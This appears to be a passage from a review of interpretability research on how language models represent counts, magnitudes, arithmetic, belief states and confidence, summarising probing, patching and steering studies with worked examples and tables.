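| GPT-2 family | 12.3–19.7% | 0.363 (one model) | 6 |

Size alone does not explain the differences in accuracy. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7 per cent of the breaks, while the smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that the training text matters more. A high R² does not guarantee good line breaking, since the count was about equally readable in the two Pythia models.

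In the stronger models, the average activations again formed a smooth curve, and features in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B tiled it, as in Haiku. The count was easiest to read in layers 3 to 18, rather than in the first two layers as in Haiku. Three directions captured 94 to 98 per cent of the variance, compared with six directions for 95 per cent in Haiku.

Using a single line width may explain part of this. Gurnee and colleagues used widths from 15 to 150 characters, so the count and the space left could vary separately. When every line is 150 characters wide, the two always add up to 150, and a probe for one also measures the other. A late layer may therefore do best because it represents the space left. Sinii and Balagansky did not intervene on the models or look for boundary heads, so they reproduced the curve and its tiling but not the rest of the circuit.

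### Why a curve may work better than a line

Suppose a model must represent 150 counts, and noise means that neighbouring counts can be distinguished only if their vectors are at least 1 apart. The table compares how long the vectors must be under four codes. All but the last are centred on zero.

| Code | Dimensions | Longest vector |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 74.5 |
| Circle with one turn | 2 | 23.9 |
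| Two equal circles, with one turn and seven turns | 4 | 4.8 |
| Separate dimension for each count | 150 | 0.7 |

Transformers repeatedly rescale the residual stream to a standard length, so a long count vector would shrink the other information stored there. Giving each count its own dimension keeps the vectors short but uses 150 dimensions and loses the order of the counts. The two circles are a compromise. The fast circle separates neighbouring counts, and the slow one distinguishes counts that are a full turn apart on the fast circle. The circles would still place count 150 next to count 1, but an open curve like Haiku's avoids this.

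Packing an ordered series into a few dimensions also produces ripples in the similarity between vectors. Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those further still become slightly similar again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this pattern by simulating 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest. They conclude that rippled curves are the best trade-off between resolution and the number of dimensions.

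That conclusion fits Haiku's curve, but the ripples alone can't show why the curve formed, because co-occurrence theory predicts them too. The boundary heads' rotation of the curve is stronger evidence for a computational benefit, because they could not do this with a single direction.

### Comparing years in GPT-2

An earlier circuit showed that a model can compare numbers without depending much on the visible order of its activations. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is a number above 32. On average, the model gave later years 81.7 percentage points more total probability than other years.

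To find the circuit, the researchers replaced activations along chosen connections with those from a sentence whose start year ended in 01. Heads in layers 5 to 9 copied the start year to the end of the sentence. The blocks that transform each token's vector separately then did the comparison. Those in layers 9 and 10 raised the probability of all later years, while the one in layer 11 mainly favoured the next 50 or so. The difference was still 72.7 points when only the circuit's connections received normal input, but it fell to −36.6 when everything except the circuit did.

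No unit performs the comparison alone, because a unit's output always favours and disfavours the same years, and its activation only sets how strongly. A unit that favours years above 50, for example, can't move its cutoff to 32. In layer 10, the combined output of the ten most important units produced a rough cutoff in the right place, and adding more units sharpened it.

The activations entering these blocks were arranged in order of the start year, but the model did not rely entirely on this order to make the comparison. Deleting the main directions of the arrangement had little effect, and removing all information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output lowered the difference only to 64.7 points. The order may still contribute in combination with other information.

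The circuit also handled prices, as in "ranges from $1732 to $17", so it was not specific to wars or dates. However, it also became active when the prompt described something that ended in 1732 and began in "17", and the model predicted a later year when it should have predicted an earlier one. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorising answers and a general ability to compare numbers.

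### Moving a person's birth year

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui tested numbers that a model recalls rather than reads. They asked Llama 2 13B for facts such as people's birth years and towns' populations, and used partial least squares to find directions in its activations that predicted its answers. They then added different amounts of one direction to the activations around the name. The table shows some of the answers for the philosopher Karl Popper and the German town of Zittau. The amounts are scaled to range from −1 to 1.

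| Amount added | Popper's birth year, first direction | Popper's birth year, fifth direction | Zittau's population |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1880 | 12,000 |
| −0.4 | 1619 | 1882 | – |
| −0.2 | 1882 | 1882 | 25,000 |
| 0 | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.4 | 1932 | 1957 | 1.3 billion |
| 1.0 | 1941 | 2012 | 7.5 billion |

The answers mostly move in the intended order, but by very uneven amounts. Popper's birth year drops to 1619 along the first direction and then returns to the nineteenth century. Zittau's population jumps to about China's and then to the world's. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the model tends to produce such figures because they are common in its training text.

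Across 100 people, the rank correlation between the push and the stated birth year averaged 0.84. For elevation it was 0.88, even though elevation was the hardest property to predict from the activations, with an R² of 0.43. For population it was only 0.65, even though R² was at least 0.79. How well a direction predicts a magnitude is therefore a poor guide to how reliably pushing along it changes the answer.

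The pushes also affected other properties. The average correlation was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others in Llama 2 7B, and 0.85 and 0.58 in the 13B model. Some spillover is reasonable, since a person born later usually dies later, but that does not explain the effects on unrelated properties. In the larger model, the directions for different properties may be more distinct, alongside a shared representation of small and large.

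El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested whether models also use such directions to compare people, as in "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" They added a direction for birth year to the activation at the second name. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, this changed more yes-or-no answers than adding a random direction did, but only in roughly the first half of the layers. Death years gave a similar result in Llama, but the latitude direction did little better than a random one. Llama answered at most 56 per cent of the latitude questions correctly, so there may have been no reliable comparison for the added direction to disrupt.

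The measure counted every changed answer, whether or not the new birth year implied that change. The result shows that these directions affect comparisons, but not that the model compares two positions along them. Cacioli's small patching effect in an early layer of Llama is ambiguous in the same way.

Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025) followed up on the side effects in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*. They trained a separate probe for each property and tested it on the others. One probe, trained to predict the year people began their careers, predicted birth years better than the birth-year probe did. The properties therefore share much of their representation, more than their real correlation would produce.

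Irrelevant numbers in a prompt can also shift this shared representation. Takagi and colleagues put worked examples about other people or places before each question. Larger numbers in the examples led to larger answers, even after the researchers controlled for the correct answer. The effect grew with the number of examples and was stronger in smaller models. With eight examples, the magnitude that the probe read at the final question mark also shifted towards the numbers in the examples. The distorted magnitude may cause the wrong answers, but the researchers did not correct it to see whether the answers improved.

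### Addition as rotation

Models could add by moving along a magnitude direction, but small errors in position would often give the wrong integer. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose that they rotate circles instead. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on all additions of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models solved with 81, 77 and 98 per cent accuracy. They describe the activation for a number a with one straight direction, for a itself, and four pairs of waves:

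cos(360° × a/T) and sin(360° × a/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The straight direction and the circles together form a generalised helix. On each circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles. For example, in 36 + 59, the last digits are 6 and 9. On the circle with T = 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so these digits have angles of 216 and 324 degrees. Their sum is 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180 degrees, the position of 5. On the circle with T = 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, so 36 and 59 have angles of 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342 degrees, the position of 95.

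The second circle gives the approximate value and the first determines the last digit, similar to the earlier example of a line combined with a circle. All four periods divide 100, so the model needs the straight direction or some other cue for sums above 99.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on an addition problem and replaced the first number's activation with the fitted helix for another number. They measured how much this raised the score of the correct answer for the new number.

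| What they inserted | Rise in the answer's score |
|---|---|
| Full activation | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles only | 6.83 |
| The same number of main directions of variation | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

The helix worked almost as well as the full activation, and most of its effect came from the circles. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect. The helix did worse than the main directions of variation for multiplying by 1.5, dividing and solving simple equations, so the models must represent something else that matters in these tasks.

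In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last token. The blocks that transform that token's vector in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into an answer. The crucial step in the middle would require products of waves, as in

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Here x and y are the angles of the two numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find where the model computes these products. They have strong evidence for the calculation's input and output circles, but they inferred the rotation between them. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models.

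### Addition as many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual units and reached a different conclusion. They tested four models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. In Llama-3-8B, 200 units per layer in the second half of the network, about 1.5 per cent of the total, were enough to produce most of the model's arithmetic accuracy.

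Many of these units respond to simple patterns in the problem. For 226 − 68, one unit is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the probability of every answer in that range. Other units respond when a number is even or when one of the numbers lies in a certain range. No single unit identifies 158, but more units support it than any other answer. Nikankin and colleagues called this a bag of heuristics and classified 91 per cent of the most important units as heuristics of this kind.

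They tested the idea by switching off all the units for one rule at a time. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent, and by less on other problems. Switching off units for several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of units whose rules did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant units per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero, even early in training.

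The rules also help explain Llama's mistakes. Problems it answered wrongly had slightly more relevant units than those it answered correctly, but the units' total support for the right answer was lower. Nikankin and colleagues argue that a true algorithm would not fail in this way. However, they chose the types of rule after looking at the units, so a unit that matches one of their patterns may have a more systematic role.

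### Reconciling the accounts

The two accounts may describe the same units at different levels. Suppose a unit responds to one direction of a circle and becomes active above a threshold. On the circle with T = 10, it might be active for results that end in 4, 5 or 6. On the circle with T = 100, it might be active for results from 40 to 60, and on the circle with T = 2, it might be active for even numbers. Each of these looks like a separate rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark's data support this reading. When they fitted the inputs to GPT-J's most important units with waves of the same four periods, the fits preserved about 75 per cent of the performance that the actual inputs gave.

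The accounts still disagree about how the model adds two numbers. A rotation would treat every pair alike, whereas a collection of learned rules could work well for some pairs and poorly for others. An experiment could distinguish these two explanations by moving one number's activation a fraction of a step around its circles. A rotation should move the sum's angle by the same fraction of a step for every pair, while separate rules would probably produce uneven changes.

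In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One used the approximate sizes of the numbers to estimate a sum of about 92, and the other used the digits 6 and 9 to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together, the two paths produced 95. Their features resemble the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found, but they are split between approximate size, which a line can represent, and the last digit, which a circle can represent.

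## Controlled experiments on how networks hold probabilities

The circuits for counting, comparing and adding work on numbers that a text states or a model recalls. Probabilities are harder to study because the word can refer to several different quantities in a language model. Suppose a text reads "There is a 70 per cent chance of rain, so take an". The 70 per cent is a chance that the text describes, and it need not equal any probability that the model computes. The model's output distribution might give "umbrella" a probability of 0.9. The model can also predict later words better if it weighs hidden causes of the text, such as whether it comes from a weather report or a novel. The probabilities of these causes form a belief state. The chance that the model's own answer to a question is right is a further quantity.

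*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) adds that the probability a model assigns to a phrase can differ from the probability it prints when asked for a number, and that both can differ from the probability that follows from the evidence.

### Belief states in a small transformer

To test whether a network holds a belief state, researchers need text whose hidden causes they know. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer on strings of the letters A, B and C. The strings came from a hidden Markov process, which moves at random between states an observer cannot see and emits a letter at each step.

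This process has three states. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the other two with probability 0.05 each. The new state then emits a letter. State 1 emits A with probability 0.85 and B or C with probability 0.075 each. State 2 favours B in the same way, and state 3 favours C.

An ideal observer who knows these rules starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state. If the letter is A, the observer multiplies these probabilities by 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075.

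Suppose the next letter is B. The observer first allows for a possible move. The probability of state 1 becomes 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.7725, and states 2 and 3 have 0.11375 each. The observer then multiplies each by the chance that the state emits B:

- state 1: 0.7725 × 0.075 = 0.058
- state 2: 0.11375 × 0.85 = 0.097
- state 3: 0.11375 × 0.075 = 0.009

These add up to 0.163, and dividing by that total gives probabilities of about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05.

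Each belief state is a point in a triangle with one corner for each hidden state. The observer starts at the centre. The letter A moves the point about three quarters of the way to corner 1. The letter B then moves it close to the side between corners 1 and 2, somewhat nearer to corner 2. If B had come before A, the point would have ended nearer to corner 1, so the position depends on the order of the letters as well as how many of each there are.

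Each letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted triangle towards one corner. Three letters produce three such triangles, the next letter puts copies of all three inside each of them, and so on. The possible belief states therefore form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Shai and colleagues used linear regression to predict the three probabilities from the 64 activations at the end of the last layer. The predictions reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of 0.0004. The pattern formed gradually during training. It still appeared when they fitted the regression to a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the predictions collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

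This result has a simpler explanation, however, because the chance of the next letter depends linearly on the belief state. For the letter A, the formula is

P(next letter is A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × P(state 1)

The next-letter probabilities therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal. The transformer has to compute these probabilities anyway, so the triangle alone does not show that the model represents anything beyond its output distribution.

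A different process makes it possible to distinguish belief states from next-bit predictions. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. An observer who knows that a new block is about to start and one who has just seen the block's first bit both give 0 and 1 equal chances of coming next, but they hold different beliefs about later bits. Across pairs of inputs, distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-bit predictions. The transformer therefore keeps information that matters only for later predictions.

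For this process, Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations of all layers, because no single layer contained the full pattern. They suggest that the last layer can drop distinctions that don't affect the next token. They did not change the activations or trace how the transformer performs the update, so the experiments show that belief states can be decoded and are orderly, but not that the transformer uses them.

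### Hidden states in pretrained models

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave similar sequences to 12 pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters, without training them further. The models' predictions generally approached the ideal observer's as the sequences grew longer. In Qwen-3-1.7B, a probe on 243 main directions of variation recovered the probabilities of three hidden states almost perfectly from layer 1 onwards. The fractal triangle also appeared, but it was visibly noisier than in the small transformer.

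The researchers then patched the activation at the current symbol with one from another sequence, using a process that changes state slowly and emits unreliable symbols, so a good prediction must combine evidence from many steps. The prediction generally changed to match the other sequence, but not when they patched layers 0 to 2, where the probe already scored well. Even replacing the whole activation in those layers had no such effect, perhaps because later layers can reread the earlier symbols, which the patch left unchanged. In OLMo-2-1B, patching failed entirely, even though a probe could decode the belief state with a high R².

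Dai and colleagues also asked whether the models perform exact Bayesian updates. They compared the belief state with simpler quantities, including a weighted combination of the last four symbols, whose weights were estimated from the sequence so far. On the slow, noisy process, this combination influenced Qwen's output more than the other approximations did, and after 64 symbols the combination's predictions were close to Qwen's. Similarly, when the researchers trained a one-layer transformer on a single process, its output weights almost exactly matched those of the best linear predictor from the last eight symbols.

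They conclude that the models approximate the ideal observer from a limited window of recent symbols. This suggests another interpretation of the belief-state triangles. Recent symbols largely determine the belief state, so a probe can recover it even if the network never updates a belief state step by step.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) comes closer to ordinary language. A teacher model wrote documents while a hidden variable moved between eight states arranged in a ring, and a student model learned from those documents. A ridge probe recovered much of the ideal observer's belief state from the student. But a control model that had seen the eight states equally often, without learning how one leads to the next, scored only about 0.08 lower in R². Most of the student's score therefore came from recognising the current state in the text, and only a small part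 from learning the transitions between states.

### An inferred mean and spread

Belief states can also concern continuous quantities. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution, such as one with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. Because each of these integers is a single token, the researchers could plot the model's output distribution directly. After about 100 numbers, it closely matched the distribution they were drawn from.

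The activations formed one smooth curve as the mean went from 300 to 700 and another as the standard deviation went from 20 to 200. Linear probes told nine means apart with 87 per cent accuracy at layer 0 and 99 per cent at layer 15. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 worked less and less well on pairs of higher means, so no single direction represented the mean over the whole range.

To see how the model updates, Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The mean of the output distribution moved quickly to 700. The standard deviation first increased and returned to 100 only after about 300 more steps. An ideal observer who assumed that one normal distribution had produced the whole list would be much slower. After 300 numbers from the new distribution, its estimates would be

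mean = (1,000 × 300 + 300 × 700) / 1,300 ≈ 392

standard deviation = √(100² + 400² × 1,000 × 300 / 1,300²) ≈ 196

Llama clearly does not follow this observer, but this doesn't show that its inference is poor, because an observer who allowed for sudden changes would also discount the old numbers. When the researchers switched the distribution back and forth several times, Llama adapted faster with each switch.

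The curved shape affects steering. Sarfati and colleagues took the average last-layer activations for means of 300 and 700 and steered the model along the straight line between them. The output's mean moved as intended, but the standard deviation rose well above 100. Steering along the curve kept it much closer to 100.

A simplified picture shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations for means from 300 to 700 lie on a 120-degree arc of a circle, and the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the distance from the circle's centre. The midpoint of the straight line between the ends of the arc is half as far from the centre as the arc is, so steering there would produce a mean of 500 but double the standard deviation.

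Curvature does not have to have this effect, however. Apart from a final rescaling, a model's output scores depend linearly on its last-layer activations, and they equal the logarithms of the probabilities up to a constant. For exact normal distributions, averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives

−[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / (4 × 100²) = −(x − 500)² / (2 × 100²) − 2

This is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and an unchanged standard deviation of 100. The spread in the experiment was wider, so Llama's scores must depart from this ideal, perhaps because they level off for numbers far from the mean.

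Sarfati and colleagues also tried to predict the activations for new combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding the separate effects of each. The predictions did not match the actual activations, so the model does not store the two in independent parts of its activations. Changing one without changing the other requires knowing how the activations vary with both.

### Searching ordinary text for belief states

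Ordinary text has no known hidden process, so nobody can calculate what an ideal observer would believe. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead looked for shapes that belief states would form, using a sparse autoencoder, a feature dictionary like the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Levinson grouped the autoencoder's 16,384 features for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and selected 13 groups whose combined activity seemed to fill a triangle or a tetrahedron.

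Features can cover different parts of a triangle without representing a mixture of hidden states. Levinson therefore tested whether position in the triangle predicted next-token probabilities better than the best single feature in the group. Five of the 13 groups passed, either near the corners or in the interior, while none of the three random groups did. The test somewhat favours position, because a position in a triangle is two numbers and a feature's activation is only one. The random groups had the same advantage and still failed, but comparing position with the best pair of features would have been fairer.

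One of the five groups had six features, and the corners of its triangle corresponded roughly to text in the third, first and second person. In a causal test, Levinson pushed the activations towards a corner and had another language model judge whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. This group scored 0.419, the highest of the eight groups tested.

This is weak evidence for a belief state, for several reasons:

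- A random group scored 0.358. If real and random groups were equally steerable, the top score among eight real and three random ones would still belong to a real group 73 per cent of the time.
- Levinson did not steer the other four groups that had passed the predictive test, because too few of their corners had recognisable descriptions. They may or may not have passed both tests.
- In the interior of the triangle, where an uncertain observer's beliefs would lie, the position predicted worse than the best single feature, with an R² of −0.003 against 0.093.

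A different group, of 26 features, gave the clearest predictive result. For all 50 tokens tested, its position was a better predictor than any single feature, both near the corners and in the interior. It is unclear what the corners represent, so the group may combine several overlapping distinctions.

### Emotions and genres in stories

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate, from 0 to 10, how happy, sad or frightening a short story was after each sentence. They averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probability for each, and divided by 10. Linear probes on layer 9 predicted these values when the model read the story without the question, with a typical error of 0.09. The probes did equally well for genres and slightly worse for an arbitrary set of concepts, with an error of 0.11.

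Emotions with similar ratings also had similar activations. The distances between emotions based on ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with those based on activations. They also had a correlation of 0.93 with distances based on human judgements of how pleasant and how arousing each emotion is.

Steering towards one emotion also affected its neighbours. Steering towards sadness, for example, raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The size of these side effects correlated with the distance between emotions (0.65) and between genres (0.42). When the researchers steered with a probe's direction at a single layer, later layers cancelled the effect, so the researchers had to steer seven layers at once. Steering with the difference between average activations for contrasting stories worked at a single layer.

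The averaged rating, which Bigelow and colleagues treat as a belief, mixes how sad a story is with how certain the model is. The average is 0.5 whether the model gives all its probability to 5 or splits it equally between 0 and 10. The probes therefore detect a degree of sadness that changes as the story unfolds. To show that the activations also hold the uncertainty, the researchers would have to predict the spread of the ratings too.

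### Units that flatten the output distribution

A model can also adjust how certain its output distribution is without changing which token is most likely. The usual measure is entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain how some units in the last layer, which they call entropy neurons, control this entropy.

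The output weights of these units are unusually large, but they point in directions that have almost no effect in the model's final conversion to token scores. The units act through layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard length. If the part of the residual stream that affects the scores has length 10, and an entropy unit adds a perpendicular vector of length 17.3, the total length doubles (√(10² + 17.3²) ≈ 20), so normalisation halves the scores.

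| | Scores of three tokens | Probabilities | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.64 |
| After | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.20 |

The order of the tokens stays the same, but the distribution is flatter.

To test this mechanism in GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues fixed each unit's activation at its average and measured how much the model's errors changed. They then repeated the test with the normalisation factor held constant, which removed much of the effect for six entropy units but made no significant difference for 100 random units. They found entropy units in models from five families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

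One of these units makes correct predictions slightly less certain but reduces the penalty when the model is confidently wrong. The effect is strongest when a passage repeats and the model can copy what came before. On the repeated part, preventing the unit from rising above its usual activation lowered the entropy by up to 70 per cent. Switching off attention heads that detect repetition lowered the unit's activation, so it gets part of its input from them.

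Stolfo and colleagues also found units that adjust the model's confidence by moving its predicted probabilities towards or away from each token's overall frequency in the training text. A model with little information about the next word can do no better than predict these frequencies.

Later work suggests that entropy units explain only part of how certain a model is. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy units before and after the training that turns a model into an assistant, so these units cannot explain why the training changes the model's confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) studied versions of GPT-2 without layer normalisation, which are overconfident. Switching off three entropy units in the original GPT-2 Medium gave it the same entropy as the version without normalisation, but their prediction errors still differed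 by 2 per cent.

Some larger models also have an internal direction that tracks uncertainty. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, gave five models up to eight labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", and calculated how uncertain an ideal observer would be. In four of the models, position along the main direction of variation in the last layer correlated with this uncertainty at about 0.65 to 0.80. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses the information that attention uses, the correlation was 0.03. Shuffling the labels removed most of the movement along this direction, so the movement did not just reflect the number of examples.

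Agarwal and colleagues then removed the direction from Pythia-410M. They could no longer read uncertainty along it, but the model's answers did not become correspondingly worse. The direction is a convenient place to read uncertainty, but the model probably holds the same information elsewhere too.

### Chances described in a text

There appears to be almost no published work on how language models internally encode a probability described in a text, such as a 70 per cent chance of rain. The closest studies examine only the models' answers. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asks models, from small open ones to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, for the word or phrase that best describes a given percentage, then asks which percentage that word or phrase represents. A consistent model should return roughly the original number, but many different internal codes could produce that result.

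A study of a model's internals would have to separate the chance of an event from the number used to express it. "A 70 per cent chance of rain" and "a 30 per cent chance that it stays dry" describe the same forecast with different numerals. If a model represents the chance of rain itself, a probe trained on sentences like the first should also give 70 per cent for the second. Researchers could also test the probe on wordings such as "seven in ten" and "likely". They could then patch the activations from a forecast of 10 per cent into one of 70 per cent and see whether the model still recommends an umbrella.

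Such a probe might fail, because the models that Cacioli tested did not align equal durations in different units. Monkeys' LIP neurons combine evidence from different shapes into a single running estimate of the odds, but it is unknown whether language models do anything similar with different descriptions of a chance.

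## Probes for whether the model's answer is right

Correctness probes predict from a model's hidden state whether its answer is right. They often do much better than guessing. It is less clear whether they detect anything that can't be inferred from the output probabilities, the text of the answer or the difficulty of the question.

### How to build a correctness probe

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, built probes for two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. The models answered 10,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, and another language model graded the answers as right or wrong. For each answer, the researchers took the hidden state h at the last token before it, when the model had finished its written reasoning. They then fitted a logistic probe:

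chance that the answer is right = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

The probe's score is 0.5 when w · h + b is 0, and 0.80 when w · h + b is 1.39. Fitting finds the weights that make the observed grades most probable, with a penalty on large weights.

A probe that reads the model's activations at the end of the question can only predict success from how the model has processed the question, while one that reads them at the end of the answer can also detect flaws in the answer, such as an unfinished sentence. All answers to the same question must go into the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the probe can do well on the test set by memorising which questions the model gets right.

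AUROC measures how well the scores rank right answers above wrong ones. To test calibration, researchers group new answers by score and count how many in each group are right. The table gives an invented example with 100 answers.

| Average score | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
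| 0.95 | 20 | 19 | 0.95 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = (20 × 0 + 20 × 0.10 + 40 × 0.10 + 20 × 0) / 100 = 0.06

The AUROC in this example is about 0.81, counting ties as half. A probe can be well calibrated without ranking answers well. A probe that gave every answer a score of 0.59, the overall share of right answers, would have an ECE of 0 but an AUROC of only 0.5.

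Xi and colleagues compared their probe with the model's verbal confidence on four sets of factual questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Questions | Answers right | ECE, verbal confidence | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

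The probe was much better calibrated on all four sets, although it was trained only on TriviaQA. It also ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.812 on EntityQuestions. The SimpleQA result is less impressive than it looks, because scoring every answer 0 would have given an ECE of 0.066.

### Evidence of hidden knowledge

Some researchers conclude that models hold more knowledge than their answers show. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) probed the tokens that contain the answer and reported that a model sometimes encodes the right answer while it writes a wrong one.

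In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben-David and colleagues (2025) compared scores from a model's internal states with scores from its output probabilities. For each question, they paired right answers with wrong ones and counted how often each score ranked the right one higher. Across three open models, the internal scores did so more often, with an average relative gap of 40 per cent. Ranking 70 per cent of pairs correctly instead of 50 would be a gap of that size. In some cases, the internal score ranked the right answer above every wrong one, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

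Hidden knowledge may also include quantities. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on a language model's hidden states, using a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did. The linear model could also beat the written answers without any labelled examples of the statistic it had to estimate, which suggests that its advantage did not come only from learning typical values from the examples.

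### What the output probabilities already contain

When a model answers wrongly, its output probabilities may still favour the right answer to some degree, so a wrong answer does not prove that the right one is hidden. The distinction matters in practice because, as *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) points out, researchers cannot read the internals of most frontier models.

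In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) cite Orgad's and Gekhman's results and ask how much of probes' advantage over the model's answers requires internal access. They asked Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe on its hidden states distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

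The output scores contained much of the same information. The model answers "yes" whenever that word's score is higher than the score for "no". The margin between the two was positive in all 1,200 cases, but it tended to be larger for valid conclusions and distinguished them from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. For example, if the margin is 4 for a valid conclusion and 2 for an invalid one, the model answers "yes" to both, but requiring a margin of at least 3 would separate them. Villuri and colleagues fitted a single threshold of this kind, which raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent on types of argument they had not used for fitting. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly because it shifted the margins.

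In Qwen3-8B, the margin reached 0.980 and the probe 0.989, so the probe could detect little that the margin missed. But some hidden information remained in Qwen3-4B, where a probe gave the right verdict on 63 per cent of the 82 cases the model got wrong.

A misplaced threshold cannot explain the 40 per cent gap that Gekhman and colleagues found. They compared rankings of answers to the same question, and adding a constant to every score does not change a ranking. Factual recall may therefore leave more information hidden than these logic problems do.

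Output confidence also performed about as well as a probe in a study of code generation. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which revise a partly masked text over several steps instead of writing one token after another. It tested how well different scores distinguish programs that passed their tests from failed attempts at the same problem. In DiffuCoder-7B, the AUROC was 0.842 for a probe and 0.838 for the entropy of the output distribution. In Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes token by token, it was 0.677 for the probe and 0.703 for the probability the model assigned to its program. The first comparison covers only 19 problems and the second 56, too few to show which method is better.

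Combining hidden states with the model's output can still improve error detection. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to an output-based detector, which raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a database, the AUROC rose by at most 0.004 because the output-based detector was already close to perfect.

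### Clues in the question and the answer

A probe may also rely on features visible in the text. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions themselves, ten features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness better than hidden states did. For the 4B model, the AUROC was 0.947 for the ten features and 0.818 for hidden states. Many of the wrong answers were fragments, so they could be identified by their form.

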